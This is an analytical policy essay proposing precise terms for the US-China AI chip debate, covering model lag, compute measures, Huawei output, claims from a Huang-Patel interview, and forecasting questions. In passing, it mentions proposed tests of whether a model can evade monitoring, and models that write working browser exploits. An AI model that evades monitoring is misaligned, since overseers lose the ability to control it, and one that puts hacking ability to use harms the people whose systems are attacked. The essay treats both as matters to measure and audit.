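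Speakers also need to say which version of the index they are using. Artificial Analysis recently changed its method, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the benchmarks it added, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI aren't comparable with public scores, which also change as new results come in. It is safest to compare two models' scores from the same day and to quote their ranges. scaling01's preliminary range for Kimi K3 was 153.9 to 158.2, and the estimated range for Mythos Preview was 158 to 166, so the ranges overlapped slightly even though the central estimates were more than five points apart.

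"Available" also needs a fixed meaning. Anthropic's staff could use some version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The company announced the model on April 7, and in early June it released Fable 5, which scores about the same. If a Chinese company released an equally good model on December 24, it would be ten months behind counting from staff access, eight and a half from the announcement, and six and a half from the release of Fable 5.

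The best default date for a model is the day any member of the public could first use it, because outsiders can check that date but not internal ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Figures for internal models should be listed separately and labelled as the developer's claims.

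Dangerous abilities belong on a separate list, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, with a test, a score and a date for each. One entry might be "writes a working attack on Chrome's engine in at least 12 percent of attempts", which both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview have achieved. GLM-5.3 will gradually drop out of the frontier categories as better models appear, but it won't get worse at hacking, so it should stay on the list until people have repaired the software it can attack.

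Any cutoff gives companies a reason to build just below it, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. A law covering models within six months of the frontier would give developers a reason to release slightly weaker ones. This is a serious objection to thresholds in law, but a debate mostly doesn't need them. People can state how many months a model is behind the frontier, and a developer gains little by increasing that lag from five and a half months to six and a half.

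Measures without cutoffs can still be gamed, because people judged by a number learn to improve the number. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), Kaplan wants to combine benchmark indexes with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. A developer might distort one of these with little effort, but distorting all of them in the same direction would be hard.

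### Relevant compute

"Compute" in this debate should always mean one of three quantities.

The largest training run is the total FLOP used to train one finished model, across all stages, with the numerical precision stated. It helps show which models a developer can build with its current methods.

Yearly research compute is all the other compute a developer uses in a calendar year to improve its models, including experiments, failed runs and synthetic data. A convenient unit is the H100-year, the work of one H100 running for a year at 40 percent of its top 16-bit speed, or about 1.25 × 10^22 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 8,000 H100-years. Kumar and Manning forecast that 60 to 70 percent of AI compute would go to uses other than training released models. Some of that is inference, so the share for research is unclear, but counting only training runs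 probably leaves out most of the compute.

The last quantity is the number of copies of a named model that can run at once:

copies = useful operations per second ÷ (operations per word × words per second for each copy).

If a model needs 10^12 operations per word and each copy writes 50 words a second, one H100 at 40 percent of its top speed can run at most eight copies. A million copies would then need at least 125,000 H100s.

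Companies keep most of these figures secret, but less strictly than they did a few months ago. According to Mowshowitz and IT之家, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their recent disclosures would help competitors but judged that the public interest mattered more. Anthropic also plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures such as how it divides its compute. A developer unwilling to do this could show an auditor the exact size of a training run and publish only a range. Brundage and colleagues use a training compute figure as an example of a claim that auditors could verify.

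None of this helps much with China. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release, and laws on both sides restrict what foreign auditors can see. For now, the Chinese figures will have to be outsiders' estimates with wide ranges. These estimates can still settle an argument when a claim falls far outside the range, as does Huang's claim of a hundredfold American advantage.

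### A profile of China's capability

"China's capability" is better defined as a short profile than as a single number. The profile's least obvious rule concerns chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In his opening statement, as transcribed by Hendrix, Senator Scott complained of reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He then said, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut." But stopping shipments to China wouldn't affect chips used remotely in those three countries, because those chips haven't gone to China.

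Rented chips should count towards a developer's training runs and research, because the resulting model is the same wherever the chips are. National totals should list them separately, because Washington can cut off access to them. It has begun to do so, and Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region have spare computing power.

Model lag needs two definitions: how far behind China's models are now, and how far behind they would be if China couldn't follow American work so closely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the first lag at six to seven months and the second at 13 to 14. It calls this close following "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the shelter of a leader. Chinese laboratories can draft by distilling American models, using efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, buying the same specialised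 training data, reading researchers' blogs or benefiting from espionage. The second lag is a better guide to what would happen if American progress stopped being visible.

| Quantity | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Model lag, released models | 6 to 7 months | Late 2026 |
| Model lag without drafting | 13 to 14 months | Late 2026 |
| Largest training run | At least 7 × 10^24 FLOP, from GLM-5's pre-training | February 2026 |
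| Yearly research compute | No reliable public estimate | |
| Copies at once, on chips inside China | Up to 14 million | End of 2025 |
| Copies at once, on chips rented abroad | Up to 8 million more | End of 2025 |
| Huawei's yearly output | 880,000 H100e | 2026 |
| The same, using only Chinese memory | About 120,000 H100e | 2026 |

The figures count copies of the model in the example above and assume that every chip runs only those copies. The estimates also include smuggled chips, whose number is very uncertain. After Huang testified in private on December 1, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had acknowledged under oath that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, which Huang had previously denied. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) also reports that, according to Meeks, Huang didn't specifically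 say that any of the chips were Nvidia's.

### Five claims from the debate

These terms make it possible to restate the main claims from Patel's interview with Huang so that evidence could count against them.

| Claim in the interview | Restated claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Huang: China has passed the threshold for a model like Mythos | During 2026, at least one Chinese developer could gather enough chips to repeat Mythos Preview's training run in 90 days | Anthropic reveals that the run took about 10^27 FLOP, which would need 325,000 H100s |
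| Patel: China has a tenth of America's FLOP | At the end of 2025, AI chips inside China had about a tenth of the total speed of those inside the United States | A better count gives more than a fifth or less than a twentieth |
| Huang: Huawei shipped "millions" of chips | Huawei finished at least two million AI chips in 2025 | Production or packaging records show fewer |
| Patel: any marginal compute helps | Another million H100e in 2027 would shorten China's model lag by at least a month | Chinese developers gain or lose that much compute and the lag stays the same |
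| Patel: a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand | A million copies of a model like Mythos would find many more usable flaws than a thousand, and China lacks the chips to run a million | The number of flaws levels off early, or China can already run a million copies |

The threshold claim is probably true if Mythos Preview took 10^26 operations. At 3 × 10^26, it becomes doubtful, because Huawei's site at Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, would need about 107 days even if its chips worked as efficiently as Nvidia's. Huang also said that China had the right type of compute. This has some support, since GLM-5 relied entirely on Chinese chips, according to a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. But GLM-5's pre-training took less than a tenth of 10^26 operations. Anthropic could settle most of the question by publishing the number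 of operations Mythos Preview took.

In a single sentence, Patel applied his ratio first to the FLOP that China is "able to actually produce" and then to the FLOP it has. For the installed stock, a tenth is a fair estimate, though Epoch AI's data suggest a seventh. 80,000 Hours says that America has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026), a second-hand account on an investment site, attributes the same factor to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, but describes it as an advantage in training compute. If that is right, the figure doesn't measure the installed stock.

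Current estimates are lower than Huang's "millions". Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 finished chips in 2025 is the highest. Each 910C contains two dies, so counting dies could give 1.6 million, which is still below two million.

A rough estimate of Patel's marginal effect is possible. China should have about 2.8 million H100e at home by the end of 2026, so another million would increase its compute by a factor of 1.36. If better methods cut the training compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, having 1.36 times as much compute is worth

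12 × log 1.36 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2 months.

We can check this estimate against an Institute for Progress calculation, reported by Heffernan, that equates a sixteenfold advantage with a lead of about 13 months. At that rate, the extra million would be worth about a month and a half. Both figures assume that developers use the new chips for the same mix of purposes as the old ones, and that none of the new chips replaces a Huawei chip. If half did, the gain would be roughly half as large. But more research compute might also help China find better methods, which neither figure includes.

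So Patel's claim still stands, but the estimated effect is fairly small. The November rule should provide a better test. If Chinese companies that depended on rented chips haven't fallen behind those with stockpiles by late 2027, Patel's side should lower its estimate.

The claim about a million hackers is weaker than it sounds. If a model like Mythos needs 10^12 operations per word, a million copies would take about 7 percent of the computing power inside China, so China could probably run them already. Anthropic hasn't published the model's size, and if it needs ten times as many operations per word, a million copies would take about 70 percent. Evaluators could test whether the extra copies matter by giving one model 1,000 attempts at a large collection of programs, then 10,000, and counting the different flaws it finds each time. If the second run finds only a few more, a thousand hackers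 would be nearly as dangerous as a million.

### Two forecasting questions

One question that should divide the two sides is whether a Chinese developer will release, by February 28, 2027, a model that scores at least as high on the ECI as Claude Fable 5.

- The source is the public index at Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, as it stands at noon UTC on April 15, 2027, which gives Epoch AI more than six weeks to test late releases.
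- A developer is Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau.
- A model counts as released if any member of the public in at least one country can use it or download it by the end of February 28, UTC. Announcements and invitation-only trials don't count.
- The answer is yes if the Chinese model's central estimate equals or exceeds Fable 5's on that day, using each model's highest-scoring entry. The ranges play no part.
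- A model without a score doesn't count. If the index no longer includes Fable 5, forecasters run the code that Ho and colleagues published on Epoch AI's last public data. If they can't, the question is void.

The deadline is based on how long Chinese models take to catch up. Fable 5 came out in early June, so a Chinese model should match it around Christmas if the lag stays at six and a half months, but not until early March if it grows to nine. In July, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would reach a score of 161, one point above Fable 5. The projected date was December 23 based on Moonshot's trend, December 31 based on Z.ai's and March 7 based on the national trend. Those forecasts came before the November rule, so someone who thinks the rule will hurt Chinese developers quickly should put the chance of a yes lower than someone who thinks those developers have plenty of compute.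 A no would be only modest evidence that chips matter, because stronger defences against distillation could also produce that result.

The other question, which tests Huang's confidence in Chinese factories, is whether the AI chips Huawei finishes in 2027 will have at least 2.5 times the total speed of those it finished in 2026.

- The source is Epoch AI's latest central estimate for each year, as published by June 30, 2028.
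- A chip counts once Huawei or a contractor has packaged it with its memory. Loose dies don't count, but finished chips with foreign dies or memory do.
- Speed is in H100e, based on 8-bit operations.
- If Epoch AI publishes only sales, they replace output for both years. If it has no estimate for one of the years, the question is void.

Global sales of AI computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year, so Huawei would lose market share if its sales grew more slowly. Epoch AI's optimistic forecast for Huawei in 2030 implies growth of only about twofold a year. Anyone who expects Huawei to replace whatever Nvidia can't sell should consider that much more likely than the forecast suggests.

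### When vague language is useful

A bill can lose political support when its terms are precise. At the December 3 hearing, Scott and Warren agreed that China shouldn't get America's best AI technology. But Scott described a race that America has to win, while Warren said that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". Both could vote for a bill to keep America "ahead". A bill that told American developers to slow down once their lead reached twelve months might well lose Scott's vote, and one that ruled out slowing down might lose Warren's.

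Some vagueness is reasonable, because people can sensibly support the same ban for different reasons, and legislators who had to agree on the purpose of every clause would pass few laws. But when an export control is vague, its purpose is left to BIS officials and to company lawyers trying to guess what those officials want.

A vague aim can also be impossible to achieve. Qian concluded from the policies people proposed to her that their implicit answer to how large the lead should be was "the larger, the better". No measurement could show that such a policy had succeeded or that it was time to relax it. She doubts that better numbers alone would change this. She thinks the worry about China is more psychological than factual, and that people who hear that Chinese models are months behind move on to another area where China seems to be winning.

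A coalition can agree on a precise measurement without agreeing on a precise goal. Scott and Warren, for example, could leave "ahead" undefined in a bill's preamble and still order an official quarterly measurement of model lag, which would commit neither of them to a target. Both would then have to argue from the same figure, which some politicians might also dislike.

### Timelines and values

Another objection is that the argument over chips is really about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), the commentary that mentions GLM-5's chips, makes this case, starting from a January 2026 Foreign Affairs article by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman. They wrote that many decisions about chips depend on whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time.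 If it accelerates, they wanted controls as tight as the government can enforce.

Brookings accepts that the choice depends on this but reaches the opposite conclusion. If AI far better than people at every mental task were a few years away, and only the best American chips could produce it, delaying China even briefly might give the United States a permanent advantage. But the commentary says scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and the leading models have become hard to tell apart. If so, strict controls would mostly shut American companies out of the largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place.

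The claim about the wall was wrong. In April, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability. The best score on its public index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's internal index than a model the company had released two months earlier, a gain that used to take about six months. Anthropic's staff got their first version of Mythos Preview two days before Brookings published the commentary.

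None of this proves that superintelligence is near, and the conditional part of Brookings' argument could still be right. People who expect superintelligence within three years have more reason to care about two months of model lag than those who expect it in thirty. But on any timeline, it matters whether a million extra chips would save China two months or ten, and whether Huawei would have made them anyway.

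The same terms work for the near-term part of the dispute over timelines. "Progress has levelled off" could mean that the best released model's ECI score rose by less than 7 points, half the recent rate, in the past twelve months. Agreeing on this definition would stop people from calling a year of rapid progress a plateau. It might not bring long-term forecasts closer together, since the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk hardly changed theirs.

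Definitions are less help with disagreements about values. Suppose Huang and Patel both accepted that selling China a million H100e would bring its best model forward by two months and keep many Chinese engineers on Nvidia's software. They might still disagree about whether the sale was a good exchange, without either being wrong about chips or models. They could still say how many months of lead they would give up for how much of the market, which neither of them did in April.
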